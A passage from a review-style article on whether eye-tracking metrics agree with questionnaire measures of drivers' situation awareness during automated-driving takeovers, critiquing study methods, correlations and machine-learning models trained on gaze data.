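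One driver's entropy could easily vary by more than this between takeovers. If trials with the same SAGAT score typically differed from their average entropy by 0.3 bits, and the five scores were equally common, entropy would explain only about 1 per cent of the variance in scores across single trials. The line also gives impossible results outside its narrow range. For the driver who checked the mirrors in the earlier entropy example, with 1.56 bits, it predicts a score of 11.9 out of 2.

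Entropy was not a significant predictor in the two earlier periods, but this does not show that it matters only after the driver has perceived the hazard. With only five data points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that the SAGAT questions covered the whole drive, so there is no strong reason to tie the scores to the last period. Drivers were steering around the hazard by then, and some of their mirror checks may have been part of that manoeuvre.

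*Using eye tracking to study the takeover process in conditionally automated driving*, a thesis supervised by two of Ding's co-authors at the University of Waterloo, reports significant differences in gaze between drivers with higher and lower SA. But the gaze patterns of drivers with higher SA were inconsistent from the takeover request until they perceived the hazard, when detecting whether a driver is ready would matter most.

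### Studies that collected both measures without correlating them

A study can show whether two measures respond alike to a new display without calculating a correlation. *From Distraction to Action* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that circled road users in red after a takeover request. It compared circling all road users, circling only those that mattered most for the takeover, and no marking. Before the request, the 36 participants spent three minutes listening to an audiobook, watching videos, playing a game or doing nothing. The car then slowed down by itself, so participants only had to look.

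After each run, participants answered 11 SAGAT questions about what they had perceived and understood. Eye-tracking glasses measured how long they fixated on the relevant things outside the car.

Without any marking, SAGAT scores depended heavily on what people had been doing. They were highest for people with no task, lower for those with an audiobook, and lowest for those with videos or games. Five of the six comparisons between tasks were significant for SAGAT scores, but none were for fixation time. People apparently looked at the traffic for similar lengths of time but learned different amounts about it.

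The effects of marking were no more consistent. Three versions of the display and four tasks give 12 comparisons between displays. SAGAT scores and fixation time both changed significantly in the same direction in two of them, neither changed in four, and only one changed in five.

In the remaining comparison, the two measures moved in opposite directions. When people had been watching videos, a display that circled every road user raised their SAGAT scores but reduced the time they spent fixating on the relevant objects. The circles may have helped them take in each object faster. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data who treated longer looking as better awareness would have concluded that the display reduced awareness.

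Zhu and colleagues do not report whether people who looked longer also scored higher. Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025), in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, could not have tested this within the same takeover. They showed 18 young drivers eight-second clips of traffic with one of three head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. One was a simple drawing of the car and its lane, another also showed surrounding traffic, and the third used augmented reality to place markings on the road scene.

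The researchers asked six SAGAT questions after clips that required a takeover, but analysed gaze only in clips that did not. This was sensible because people took over at different moments, so their gaze recordings would have covered different lengths of time, but it means the two measures describe different clips. The gaze metrics also measured how often and for how long drivers looked at the display, not how well they searched the road.

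In the most complex traffic, people using the augmented-reality display fixated on it about 2.7 times on average and answered 84 per cent of the SAGAT questions correctly. People using the display that showed surrounding traffic fixated on it about 5.2 times and answered 24 per cent correctly. This fits the idea that drivers need to look less at a good display. In simple traffic, however, people fixated on the two displays about equally often (6.2 and 6.0 times), with SAGAT scores of 93 and 57 per cent. Each of these averages comes from only six people, so neither pattern is firm.

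### Using gaze in place of a questionnaire

Some recent research uses gaze to measure SA without comparing it with questionnaires. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) cites earlier eye-tracking research to justify using gaze both to measure SA and to decide how a car should adapt its takeover requests. If gaze is only weakly linked to what individual drivers know, such a car could adapt its requests for the wrong drivers.

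Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, combined pupil area, saccade duration and fixation duration into one score. They weighted the three using CRITIC, a statistical method that gives more weight to measures that vary a lot and overlap little with the others. The weights therefore depend on patterns in the eye data, not on what drivers knew. The researchers recruited 42 people and kept usable data from 27, but did not give them an awareness questionnaire to check the score against.

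Checking the score is especially important because it uses the five seconds before the takeover request, when participants were watching videos and answering questions, or reading the news and sending messages. It probably reflects how they looked at those tasks more than what they knew about the road. Wan and colleagues call the score "SA-related", which is more cautious than calling it SA, but even that relationship has not yet been shown.

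To test agreement directly, researchers would give drivers the same task, traffic and time budget, and check whether those with better gaze scores also answered more questions correctly. This would need more drivers than most takeover studies have. If the true correlation were 0.255, as Grundgeiger and colleagues found for level 1 questions among anaesthetists, the test would need nearly 120 drivers for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. None of the takeover experiments above had more than 48.

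Monitoring a driver by gaze in a car would require still finer agreement, because the system must detect whether the driver is aware during the current takeover, not whether that driver is generally more aware than others. Researchers could test this by checking whether gaze measures and SAGAT scores rise and fall together across many takeovers by the same driver. Ding and colleagues' experiment suits this test because each driver completed eight scenarios, but two questions per scenario would make each score very rough.

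Combining many gaze metrics may give closer agreement than using any one alone. In *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, a trained model's predictions correlated at 0.719 with measured situation awareness. But *Measuring Driver Perception* compared gaze and memory for each road user separately, and found that where drivers had looked did not predict which road users they recognised a minute later.

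The table sets out what each takeover study compared.

| Study | Questionnaire | Gaze metric | Level of analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2021 | SAGAT | Time on the driving scene, spread of gaze | Across three tasks | Longer and more widely spread looking went with better SA |
| Ding and colleagues | SAGAT, two questions per trial | Stationary gaze entropy | Five group averages | R² of .949 in the last period, not significant in the other two |
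| *Understanding drivers' situation awareness in highly automated driving* | SAGAT and SART | Areas looked at | Conditions | All three changed with time, but only SAGAT separated ten seconds from self-chosen time |
| *Impact of the driver's visual engagement on situation awareness and takeover quality* | SA at the request | Looks at the task screen and mirrors after the request | Conditions | Poorer SA and fewer mirror checks both followed from engagement in the task |
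| Zhu and colleagues | SAGAT, 11 questions | Fixation time on relevant objects | Conditions | Same direction in 2 of 12 display comparisons, opposite in 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | SAGAT, six questions | Fixations on the head-up display | Conditions, in different clips | No consistent pattern |
| Wan and colleagues | None | Pupil area, saccade and fixation duration | No comparison possible | Agreement untested |

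## Why do the two kinds of measure disagree?

Eye trackers and questionnaires disagree partly because drivers can look at a vehicle without noticing it, or notice it without looking straight at it. The rest of the disagreement comes from how researchers collect and analyse the scores. A better experiment can correct faults of method, but eye-movement data would still not establish what a driver knew.

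### Looking and noticing

*Measuring Driver Perception*, by Jork Stapel and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology, tested the link between looking and noticing for each road user separately. The study involved manual driving on real roads, not takeovers. Thirteen men from the researchers' department drove an instrumented Toyota Prius through 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft. An eye tracker recorded their gaze while cameras tracked the other road users. After each turn, the driver parked and picked out the road users he recognised from a set of photographs. On average, about eight photographs came from the turn he had just made and 12 from an earlier session at the same junction.

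One of the researchers judged which road users were relevant to each turn, for example because the driver had to give way to them. The drivers' gaze came within 2 degrees of 72.8 per cent of the relevant road users and 27.8 per cent of the irrelevant ones. The drivers later recognised 36.1 per cent of the relevant road users and 19.4 per cent of the irrelevant ones. They also recognised 18 per cent of the road users who had never been within 10 degrees of their gaze.

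A direct look seems to have helped mainly when the road user was relevant. In the published counts, drivers recognised 40 per cent of the relevant road users they had looked at directly, but only 19 per cent of those who stayed more than 10 degrees from where they were looking. For irrelevant road users, a direct look made almost no difference (21 per cent against 18 per cent). Drivers may have looked at some cyclists, for example, and dismissed them because they were not in the way. The 19 per cent is a rough figure because only 32 relevant road users stayed beyond 10 degrees.

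Gaze predicted recognition poorly. Drivers recognised so few road users that a model that always predicted "not recognised" would be right 70.7 per cent of the time. Adding eight gaze measures raised this to 72.8 per cent, only 15 more correct predictions out of 706. The same measures predicted whether a road user was relevant with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gaze was therefore a much better indicator of what drivers were prioritising than of what they would later recognise.

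Stapel and colleagues warn that the recognition scores understate what drivers knew during the turn. About a minute passed before the test, the photographs showed little of the surroundings, and drivers rated the task's difficulty at 8.6 out of 10. A driver could have given way to a silver Toyota and then failed to tell it from a silver Volkswagen. The researchers saw no unsafe driving, which would be surprising if drivers had missed 71 per cent of the traffic.

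The 18 per cent figure may overstate how much drivers noticed in their peripheral vision, because they also "recognised" 6.7 per cent of the photographs from the earlier session, and the system could not register a look at someone its cameras had not yet detected. The experiment is good evidence that gaze is a poor predictor of what drivers can recognise a minute later, but weaker evidence about what they know at the time.

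Other research also suggests that drivers use more than the centre of their vision. Bickerdt, Wendland and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond the tracked line of sight* that the usual limits for recognising objects do not apply to natural viewing of a wide scene, because they come mostly from laboratories where people fixed their gaze on one point and saw isolated objects on a single screen. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* similarly calls the idea of a fixed useful field, reaching about 15 degrees from the point of gaze, a common misconception. Any rule that counts a van as seen at 2 degrees from the point of gaze and missed at 3 is therefore stricter than human vision.

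Such rules perform badly even without a one-minute delay. For *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues had 20 people drive in virtual reality and press a button on the steering wheel as soon as they noticed each vehicle, pedestrian or two-wheeler. The researchers then tested the rule that drivers are aware of whatever they have looked at in the past ten seconds. The rule was right 46.9 per cent of the time, while always answering "unaware" would have been right 53.0 per cent of the time. The ten-second limit may explain some of the errors, because the researchers counted drivers as aware of an object from the button press onwards, however long ago they had looked at it.

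Drivers can also look straight at something and miss it, which crash researchers call "looked but failed to see". *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a review, finds ample experimental evidence of this, for instance when a driver's attention is elsewhere. A driver thinking about an email can watch the road and still miss a van.

Some of these drivers may have seen the vehicle and then forgotten it. In *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019), 45 people wearing eye-tracking glasses drove a simulator up to a junction where vehicles were approaching from both sides. The researchers stopped the simulation as each driver began to pull out and asked what was coming. Sixteen drivers failed to report a motorcycle, although 11 of them had looked directly at it.

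Those 11 drivers had looked at the missed motorcycle for about as long as at one they reported in another trial. But the time between their last look and pulling out was longer for missed motorcycles, averaging 2.19 seconds compared with 1.03 seconds for reported ones. They had also turned their heads more often during that time, so newer information may have displaced the motorcycle from memory. With only 11 drivers, however, the researchers could easily have failed to detect a real difference in looking time, so some of these drivers may never have taken the motorcycle in.

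Brain activity may help to show whether drivers take in what they look at. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye-Fixation Related Electroencephalography Technique for Predicting Situation Awareness*, recorded 30 people's eye movements and brain activity during simulated automated driving. A model based on brain activity just after people fixated on an important object predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether they would answer the SAGAT question about it correctly. Two glances at a van could therefore be identical in the eye-tracking data but differ in what the driver took in.

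### Scores from different moments

A questionnaire and an eye tracker can also disagree because they cover different parts of the takeover. Suppose the driver at the roadworks has ten seconds instead of seven. The table shows which events could affect three scores: SAGAT with a freeze at four seconds, a count of mirror glances over all ten seconds, and SART at the end. The SAGAT score would have to come from a separate but identical takeover.

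| Seconds after the request | Event | SAGAT at 4 s | Mirror glances over 10 s | SART afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Looks up and sees the cones | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Glances in the mirror and sees the van | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Glances again and realises that the van is gaining | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Merges smoothly behind the van | No | No | Yes |

At the four-second freeze, the driver knows there is a van but not that it is gaining, so the SAGAT score is mediocre. Two mirror glances make the gaze score look good, although one came after the freeze. The SART score is probably high too, partly because the merge went well. Each score could be accurate for the period it covers.

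Awareness changes quickly enough for these differences to matter. In *How task demands influence driver behaviour in conditionally automated driving* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), drivers' awareness improved as the time budget increased, levelling off at 7 to 9 seconds in the centre lane and at 5 to 7 seconds in a side lane. This may be because a driver in the centre lane has traffic on both sides to check. With a freeze at five seconds, drivers in the centre lane would therefore be further from their best score than drivers in a side lane.

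The meaning of a gaze metric also changes during the takeover. In the 2017 clip experiment by Lu and colleagues, people divided their gaze about equally between the road and the mirrors from two to four seconds. From seven seconds onwards, they looked mostly at the road and glanced at the mirrors less often, while their knowledge of the other cars' speeds kept improving. The researchers suggest that people first work out where the cars are and then watch individual ones. Frequent mirror glances may therefore be a good sign at three seconds, but at 15 seconds they may mean the driver is still working out where the cars are.

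Drivers also look at different things once they have control. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that drivers in a simulator looked at the speedometer more often and for longer as time passed after a takeover. It suggests that checking the speed could briefly delay attention to the road. Stationary gaze entropy calculated over a long window would combine these speed checks with the earlier search for hazards.

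Researchers can correct much of this mismatch by counting gaze only up to the moment of the freeze. Staggering the freezes, as Gao and colleagues did, would also show whether gaze and knowledge develop together. SART is harder to align because drivers rate the whole event and cannot easily leave out how it ended.

### Perception in one score, all three levels in the other

Even when both scores refer to the same moment, they may cover different levels of awareness. Gaze mostly reflects perception, while a SAGAT total usually combines perception, understanding and anticipation. Adding questions that gaze cannot predict lowers the correlation between gaze and the SAGAT total.

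Combining the three levels of awareness into a total score can weaken its correlation with gaze. Suppose gaze correlates at 0.5 with drivers' level 1 answers but not at all with their level 2 and 3 answers. If scores at the three levels vary equally and are uncorrelated, gaze will correlate with the total at 0.5 ÷ √3, or 0.29. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, a researcher would need about 29 drivers to test the level 1 correlation but about 92 to test the correlation with the total. In practice, drivers who perceive more probably also understand more, so the correlation should weaken less than this. Grundgeiger and colleagues found a similar pattern in anaesthetists, whose gaze was weakly related to their level 1 answers but not to an expert's judgement of their overall awareness.

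*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports test-track experiments in which drivers looked at a threat but did not understand that they needed to act. Drivers supervised a reliable automated car for 30 minutes, until the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object, even though the researchers had reminded drivers to supervise the car or explicitly told them its limits. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations.

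An eye tracker would have counted the object as seen, and those drivers might well have answered a level 1 question about it correctly. Asking them whether the car would stop by itself would have been more likely to reveal their mistake. This mistake should be rarer after a takeover request, because the alarm signals that drivers must act. But a driver can still see a van and wrongly assume there is room to merge in front of it.

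Reporting questionnaire scores separately for the three levels of situation awareness would prevent questions about understanding from hiding a link between gaze and perception, but it would not make gaze a better measure of understanding.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Low reliability can also hide agreement, because it lowers the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

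Suppose that drivers' gaze and knowledge truly correlate at 0.60, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.50 and the gaze metric 0.80. Measurement error would then lower the expected correlation between the two measures to 0.60 × √(0.50 × 0.80), or about 0.38. These reliabilities are illustrative and do not come from a takeover study.

A study needs about 20 drivers to detect a correlation of 0.60 with 80 per cent power, and roughly 50 to detect one of 0.38. With 30 drivers, the chance of a significant result when the true correlation is 0.38 is only about 55 per cent. If two research groups each ran the same experiment with 30 drivers, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that only one of them would find a significant correlation. Studies can therefore seem to contradict each other because of noise alone.

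Repeating the takeover reduces the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over several equivalent takeovers:

reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here, k is the number of takeovers and r is the reliability of a measure taken from one takeover. Averaging four takeovers would raise the questionnaire's reliability from 0.50 to 0.80 and the gaze metric's from 0.80 to 0.94. The expected correlation would rise to 0.52, and about 27 drivers would be enough to detect it. However, it is difficult to keep the takeovers equivalent once drivers know what to expect.

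Noise in the two scores pulls their correlation towards zero but does not, on average, reverse it, so noise is a poor explanation for any consistent finding that drivers who look longer know less. The formula for this effect assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. A shared source of error, such as stress, could make the observed correlation higher than the formula predicts.

### Averages can agree when drivers do not

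Averaging can make a relationship look much stronger, and whether this is misleading depends on what the researcher averages. In the dial experiment by de Winter and colleagues, the correlation between looking at a dial and responding was 0.31 for individual crossings. When the researchers averaged each student's looking and responses over about 600 crossings, the correlation across students was 0.78.

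Averaging each student's results removed much of the luck in single responses, so 0.78 is a reasonable estimate of how closely students' general scanning and performance were related. Some of that relationship may be due to effort, because keen students would look more and respond more. The lower figure is more relevant to a car that must judge its driver during one takeover.

Averaging over all the drivers in a condition, by contrast, removes the differences between them. In the invented example below, four drivers each go through three takeovers with different time budgets. The first figure in each cell is the share of gaze on the mirrors, and the second is the SAGAT score.

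| Time budget | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C | Driver D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4%, 30% | 4%, 70% | 16%, 30% | 16%, 70% | 10%, 50% |
| 7 seconds | 6%, 35% | 6%, 75% | 18%, 35% | 18%, 75% | 12%, 55% |
| 9 seconds | 8%, 40% | 8%, 80% | 20%, 40% | 20%, 80% | 14%, 60% |

The three averages in the last column lie on a straight line, so they correlate at exactly 1. Across the 12 individual takeovers, the correlation is only 0.05, and within each time budget it is zero. Ding and colleagues also calculated their near-perfect correlation from averages.

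The 2017 clip experiment shows a similar contrast in real data. As viewing time increased, people's gaze changed and their reconstructions of the traffic improved. But among the 21 people with usable eye-tracking data, those who glanced at the mirrors more often did not place the cars more accurately. The correlation between glance frequency and position error was 0.25, so frequent glancers did slightly worse, if anything. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

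### What better studies could and could not fix

A single experiment could avoid most of the methodological problems. Each driver would complete several equivalent takeovers. The researchers would freeze the simulation at unpredictable moments and analyse only the gaze data recorded before each freeze. They would score the three levels of situation awareness separately and compare drivers who had the same traffic and time budget. If gaze and SAGAT scores still disagreed, noise, timing and averaging would be much less likely causes.

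The two kinds of measure would probably disagree somewhat even with perfect equipment. Drivers sometimes look at a van without taking it in, or notice it from the corner of the eye, and drivers who look at it in similar ways can judge its speed differently. Better gaze scores could account for peripheral vision, but only by estimating the probability that the driver noticed something.

Some forgetting happens between the screen going blank and the driver answering, and some is a real loss of awareness during the takeover. Asking sooner would reduce the number of drivers who knew about the van when the screen went blank but forgot it before answering. But a driver who saw the van at three seconds and has lost track of it by five is less aware during the takeover. SAGAT could detect that loss, while a gaze score that counts the van as seen from the first glance would miss it.

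## Can a model recover a driver's awareness from eye movements alone?

No single gaze metric closely tracks what individual drivers know, but a model can combine many metrics. To build one, a researcher records people's eye movements during takeovers or while they watch traffic clips, then reduces each recording to numbers called features, such as the number of fixations on each mirror. The researcher also obtains an SA score for the same event by another method, such as SAGAT, and a program searches for a rule that predicts the score from the features. If the rule also works on recordings not used to build it, a car could in principle estimate awareness without questioning the driver.

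The best-known attempt for takeovers is *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, which Feng Zhou, Jessie Yang and Joost de Winter released in 2021. They reused data from the 2020 scene-rebuilding experiment by Lu, Happee and de Winter, in which 32 people each watched 33 clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, for a total of 1,056 viewings. For each viewing, Zhou's team put the errors in the number, positions and speeds of the cars on a common scale and combined them with equal weight into an SA score from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect).

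They then calculated 16 features from the eye-tracking data and fitted LightGBM, a model that uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts the viewings with yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were more than two fixations on the rear-view mirror, and predicts a score for each group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. To test the model, the researchers divided the viewings into ten parts and predicted the scores in each part with a model trained on the other nine.

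The predictions correlated at 0.719 with the measured scores. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical prediction error, was 0.121, or about 12 points on a scale of 100. Predicted awareness was higher when drivers made more fixations on the rear-view mirror and lower when they made more on the road. This makes sense because they could find the cars behind them only by using the mirrors.

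### The correlation does not fit the error

A correlation of 0.719 would be much stronger than most of the links between gaze and knowledge in earlier studies. But the published error suggests a weaker one. If a model's predictions are well calibrated, so that viewings with a predicted score of 0.7 really do average 0.7, the two figures are tied together:

error = spread × √(1 − r²)

Here, the spread is the standard deviation of the measured scores, which equals the error from predicting the average score every time. Zhou, Yang and de Winter also tested simpler models on the same data. Linear regression had an error of 0.126 and a correlation of 0.361, which together imply a spread of about 0.135 (0.126 ÷ √(1 − 0.361²)). The last column of the table shows the correlation implied by each model's error and that spread.

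| Model | Published error | Published correlation | Correlation implied by the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.126 | 0.361 | 0.36 (used to find the spread) |
| Random forest | 0.123 | 0.412 | 0.41 |
| XGBoost | 0.127 | 0.691 | 0.34 |
| LightGBM | 0.121 | 0.719 | 0.44 |

The random forest, which averages many separate trees, fits the formula almost exactly, but the two boosted-tree models do not. XGBoost made slightly larger errors than linear regression, yet its published correlation is nearly twice as high. LightGBM's correlation of 0.719 implies an error of about 0.094, and the published error differs from this by far more than rounding could explain.

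Badly calibrated predictions could produce both of LightGBM's figures. For example, every prediction could be about 0.08 too high, or the predictions could vary only about a fifth as much as they should. But a simple rescaling would correct either fault, and training the model to keep errors small should already have done so. The correlations for the boosted trees may instead have come partly from data used in training. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

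A correlation of 0.719 would mean that gaze accounts for 52 per cent of the variation in scores, while 0.44 would mean about 20 per cent. At 0.44, the model's typical error is only about 10 per cent smaller than the error from always predicting the average score. That is still a real relationship, but it is too weak to judge one driver's awareness in one takeover.

### When the same drivers appear in training and testing

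Even the lower figure may be too high for drivers whose data was not used to train the model. Data leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use gets into the training data from the test data, often because both contain repeated measurements of the same people.

Suppose that one participant has large pupils and usually rebuilds scenes well, while another has small pupils and usually does badly. A model trained on some of their viewings can predict how well they do on the rest from pupil size alone. The model is only identifying the participant, so it will fail on a new driver who has large pupils but poor awareness of the traffic.

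Zhou, Yang and de Winter do not describe any step to keep each person's viewings together. With a random split into ten parts, each test would include about three viewings by a given person, and the training data would include the other 30. Viewings of the same clip would also appear in both the training and test data. Some clips were probably harder to rebuild than others, and a model could learn a clip's typical score from how most people's eyes moved while watching it. The researchers also used the same ten-part split to choose which features to keep, which tends to favour features that happen to suit the test data.

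The risk of leakage is easier to see in the later model by Avetisyan and colleagues, which combined gaze with heart rate, skin conductance and facts about the driver. The researchers trained it on 1,634 self-ratings from 44 people, about 37 each, and again describe a ten-part split without any grouping by driver. The two most important features were the driver's age and knowledge of automated cars. Neither changes during a drive, so neither can explain why a driver is more aware at one moment than at another. Together with gender, however, they come close to identifying the driver, so a model could use them to predict that person's usual rating.

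Leakage might also explain why the model predicted higher awareness the more often drivers fixated on the game they were playing, a result the researchers call somewhat counterintuitive. If the drivers who looked at the game most also tended to rate their own awareness highly, the model could pick up that difference between people even if looking at the game doesn't help anyone follow the traffic.

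This model's error and correlation are also hard to reconcile. Its predictions correlated at 0.78 with the ratings, with an error of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 3. If the predictions were well calibrated, the ratings would need a standard deviation of 1.42, close to the scale's maximum of 1.5. Nearly nine in ten ratings would have to be 0 or 3, in roughly equal numbers. If the four ratings were equally common, an error of 0.89 would imply a correlation of about 0.6.

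### Gaze or the clock?

A model could also do well on the clip data by inferring how long each clip lasted. People learn more and make more fixations when they have longer to look, so a high fixation count on the rear-view mirror could mean that the person searched well or just that the clip was long.

The researchers' results make this a serious possibility. They also trained a version of the model on 28 measures, 12 of which did not come from the eye tracker, and clip length was the most important predictor in that version. Removing clip length still left the fixation counts, which can roughly substitute for it.

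The model was probably picking up more than the length of each clip, because otherwise more fixations on the road should also have gone with higher scores, and they went with lower ones. This could be because people who watched only the road missed the cars behind, or because the clips with a stationary car ahead drew people's eyes to the road and never lasted more than nine seconds.

The same question arises for *Modeling Drivers’ Situation Awareness During Takeover Using Machine Learning and Explainable AI* (2026), a laboratory experiment with 39 people that measured awareness with both SAGAT and SART. Its strongest predictors were the total number of fixations, the total time spent looking and the number of gaze switches, all of which increase the longer a person looks.

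In a real takeover, the car can already measure the time since it issued the request. An eye tracker is worth adding only if it predicts the driver's awareness better than elapsed time alone, for instance by distinguishing a driver who has searched the road for five seconds from one who has spent that time finishing a text message.

### Adding brain activity and other signals

Studies that combine gaze with other signals give some idea of how much gaze contributes. In *Multimodal Sensing and Computational Intelligence for Situation Awareness Classification in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people in simulated Level 3 driving. The participants did one of three tasks before each takeover request, then gathered information from the road and answered SAGAT questions. The researchers trained several models to classify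 each person's awareness from 23 features of the period after the request. The best model, a neural network, was right 90.6 per cent of the time, and combining the two kinds of signal worked better than using either alone.

The 90.6 per cent figure should be compared with the score a model would get by always giving the most common label, which would be 80 per cent if 80 per cent of the trials were labelled "high awareness". Yang and colleagues also compared five types of model, different ways of turning SAGAT scores into labels and different sets of features, and the best result from so many combinations is usually partly luck. The three tasks made different demands on visual attention, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising which task a person had just been doing. The figure is a fair estimate of how well the network would work for a new driver only if the people in the test data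 were absent from the training data.

The most careful figures for gaze alone come from a flight simulation. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) had 31 people monitor dials, an autopilot, radio messages and fuel tanks for 24 minutes. The simulation froze at unpredictable times, about every two minutes, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of SA. The researchers adjusted the scores for question difficulty and averaged them over three successive freezes to reduce noise. Besides eye movements, they recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and two measures of brain activity.

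They measured success with Q², the share of the variation in held-out scores that the predictions account for. A value of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value means they are worse.

| Signals | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Electrical brain activity (EEG) alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
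| Eye tracking and EEG | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| All six sensors, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

For total awareness, a Q² of 0.23 is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.48. This is close to the 0.44 implied by the clip model's error, although the tasks and awareness scores were quite different. The two estimates are not conclusive, but they make a correlation of 0.719 from gaze alone seem less likely.

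Eye tracking also predicted level 3 answers better than level 1 answers, which does not fit well with the view that gaze reflects only perception. However, the eye features covered pupil size, blinks, fixation length and how often the eyes returned to the same places, but not which dial or tank a person was looking at. They may therefore have captured effort or a steady scanning routine, either of which could accompany good anticipation.

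Smith and colleagues state clearly that they divided the data into five parts and that every participant appeared in all five. The results therefore measure how well the models work for people already represented in the training data. Averaging the scores may cause another leak. The score for the fifth freeze combines answers from the fourth, fifth and sixth, while the score for the sixth combines answers from the fifth, sixth and seventh. Neighbouring scores therefore share two-thirds of their answers, and one may be in the training data while the other is in the test data.

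To guard against chance, Smith and colleagues shuffled the awareness scores between trials 50 times and built new models each time, none of which performed as well as the originals. They also screened out models that did much worse on a participant left out of the fitting. But shuffling scores across all the trials breaks the link between each person and their usual score, so a model that only recognised people would beat the shuffled versions too. Shuffling only within each participant would be a stricter comparison. The researchers doubt that the predictions are accurate enough yet to use in real time.

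Information about the road may help more than extra sensors on the driver. In *Developing Interpretable Predictive Models of Driver Situational Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Park (2025) had 56 people drive manually through simulated junctions, paused the simulation and asked about every pedestrian they had noticed. The model could use gaze, driving behaviour, personal details and the pedestrians' positions. Its most important features included the pedestrian's and the car's distances from the centre of the junction and the car's speed. Park concludes that gaze alone is not enough to predict awareness accurately.

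Much of what this model learned may have been which pedestrians are easy to miss. That could help a warning system point out pedestrians whom most drivers overlook, but it is little help in determining what a particular driver has noticed. Biswas and colleagues came closer to doing that by using button presses from their virtual-reality experiment to train a model that estimates which objects the driver is aware of at each moment. The model used both the whole scene and where the gaze fell relative to each object. It did better than simple gaze-based rules, again with the help of information that an eye tracker does not supply.

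### Prediction without a measure of awareness

These models were all built to predict an SA score, however imperfect, but Wan and colleagues had no such score. They calculated an "SA-related" score by giving pupil area 36 per cent of the weight, saccade duration 33 per cent and fixation duration 31 per cent. They also had to decide whether each measure should raise or lower the score. They assumed that large pupils and long fixations indicate lower awareness, and that long saccades indicate higher awareness because they reflect a better search for information.

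At least one of those assumptions is questionable, because longer fixations went with higher awareness in the clip model. Both results may be right, since Wan and colleagues recorded people who were occupied with another task before the takeover request, while the people in the clip experiment were studying traffic. Only a separate test of what drivers knew could show whether long fixations indicate higher or lower awareness.

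Wan and colleagues instead tested whether the score was related to how quickly drivers pressed a button to take over. Drivers with higher scores tended to respond sooner, and when the researchers trained LightGBM to classify reaction times, the score contributed more than age, gender, driving experience, the task or the type of takeover. This would support the score as a predictor of reaction time. It cannot show that the score measures awareness, because tiredness could lengthen a driver's fixations and slow the button press even if the driver knew just as much. Treating the result as proof would be circular, because it would assume that the eye data measure awareness.

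The evidence for predicting reaction time is also weak. The model's accuracy was 0.818, but the researchers tested it on a random fifth of 108 trials, or about 22. It therefore got 18 right, and with so few trials its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 93 per cent. The next-best model, with an accuracy of 0.727, got 16 right. The 108 trials came from 27 drivers, and a random split would almost never put all of a driver's trials in the test set. Nearly every test trial therefore came from someone whose other reaction times were in the training data, along with that person's age, gender and driving experience.

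### Designing a sound test

To test whether a model can infer awareness from gaze in drivers it was not trained on, researchers need to exclude all of those drivers' data from training. With 32 participants, they could train on 31, predict the scores of the remaining one, and repeat this for each participant. Each time, they should choose features and settings using only the training participants. They should also exclude some traffic scenes from training, so that the model cannot succeed by recognising a clip.

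Researchers should also give a second model only the time since the takeover request and test it on the same drivers. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.40 with the awareness scores, and adding gaze data raises the correlation to 0.44. Time alone would then account for 16 per cent of the variation in scores, and gaze would add only about 3 percentage points. A paper that reported only the 0.44 would make eye movements seem much more informative than that. Comparing drivers at the same moment after the request would be better still, because elapsed time could not then help predict their scores.

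The awareness score has to come from something other than eye movements, such as questions with right answers asked during an unpredictable freeze. Researchers also need to report the score's reliability along with the model's accuracy, because at a reliability of 0.50, even perfect predictions of drivers' true awareness would be expected to correlate with the score at only about 0.71.

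## Which measure better predicts how well the driver takes over?

Neither questionnaires nor eye movements have consistently predicted how safely drivers take over. The strongest single result is a correlation of 0.78 between eye movements and performance, but participants in that study were watching dials rather than driving. In the largest takeover experiment to use both methods, measures of situation awareness predicted how soon drivers reacted but not how smoothly or safely they then drove.

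### What counts as a good takeover?

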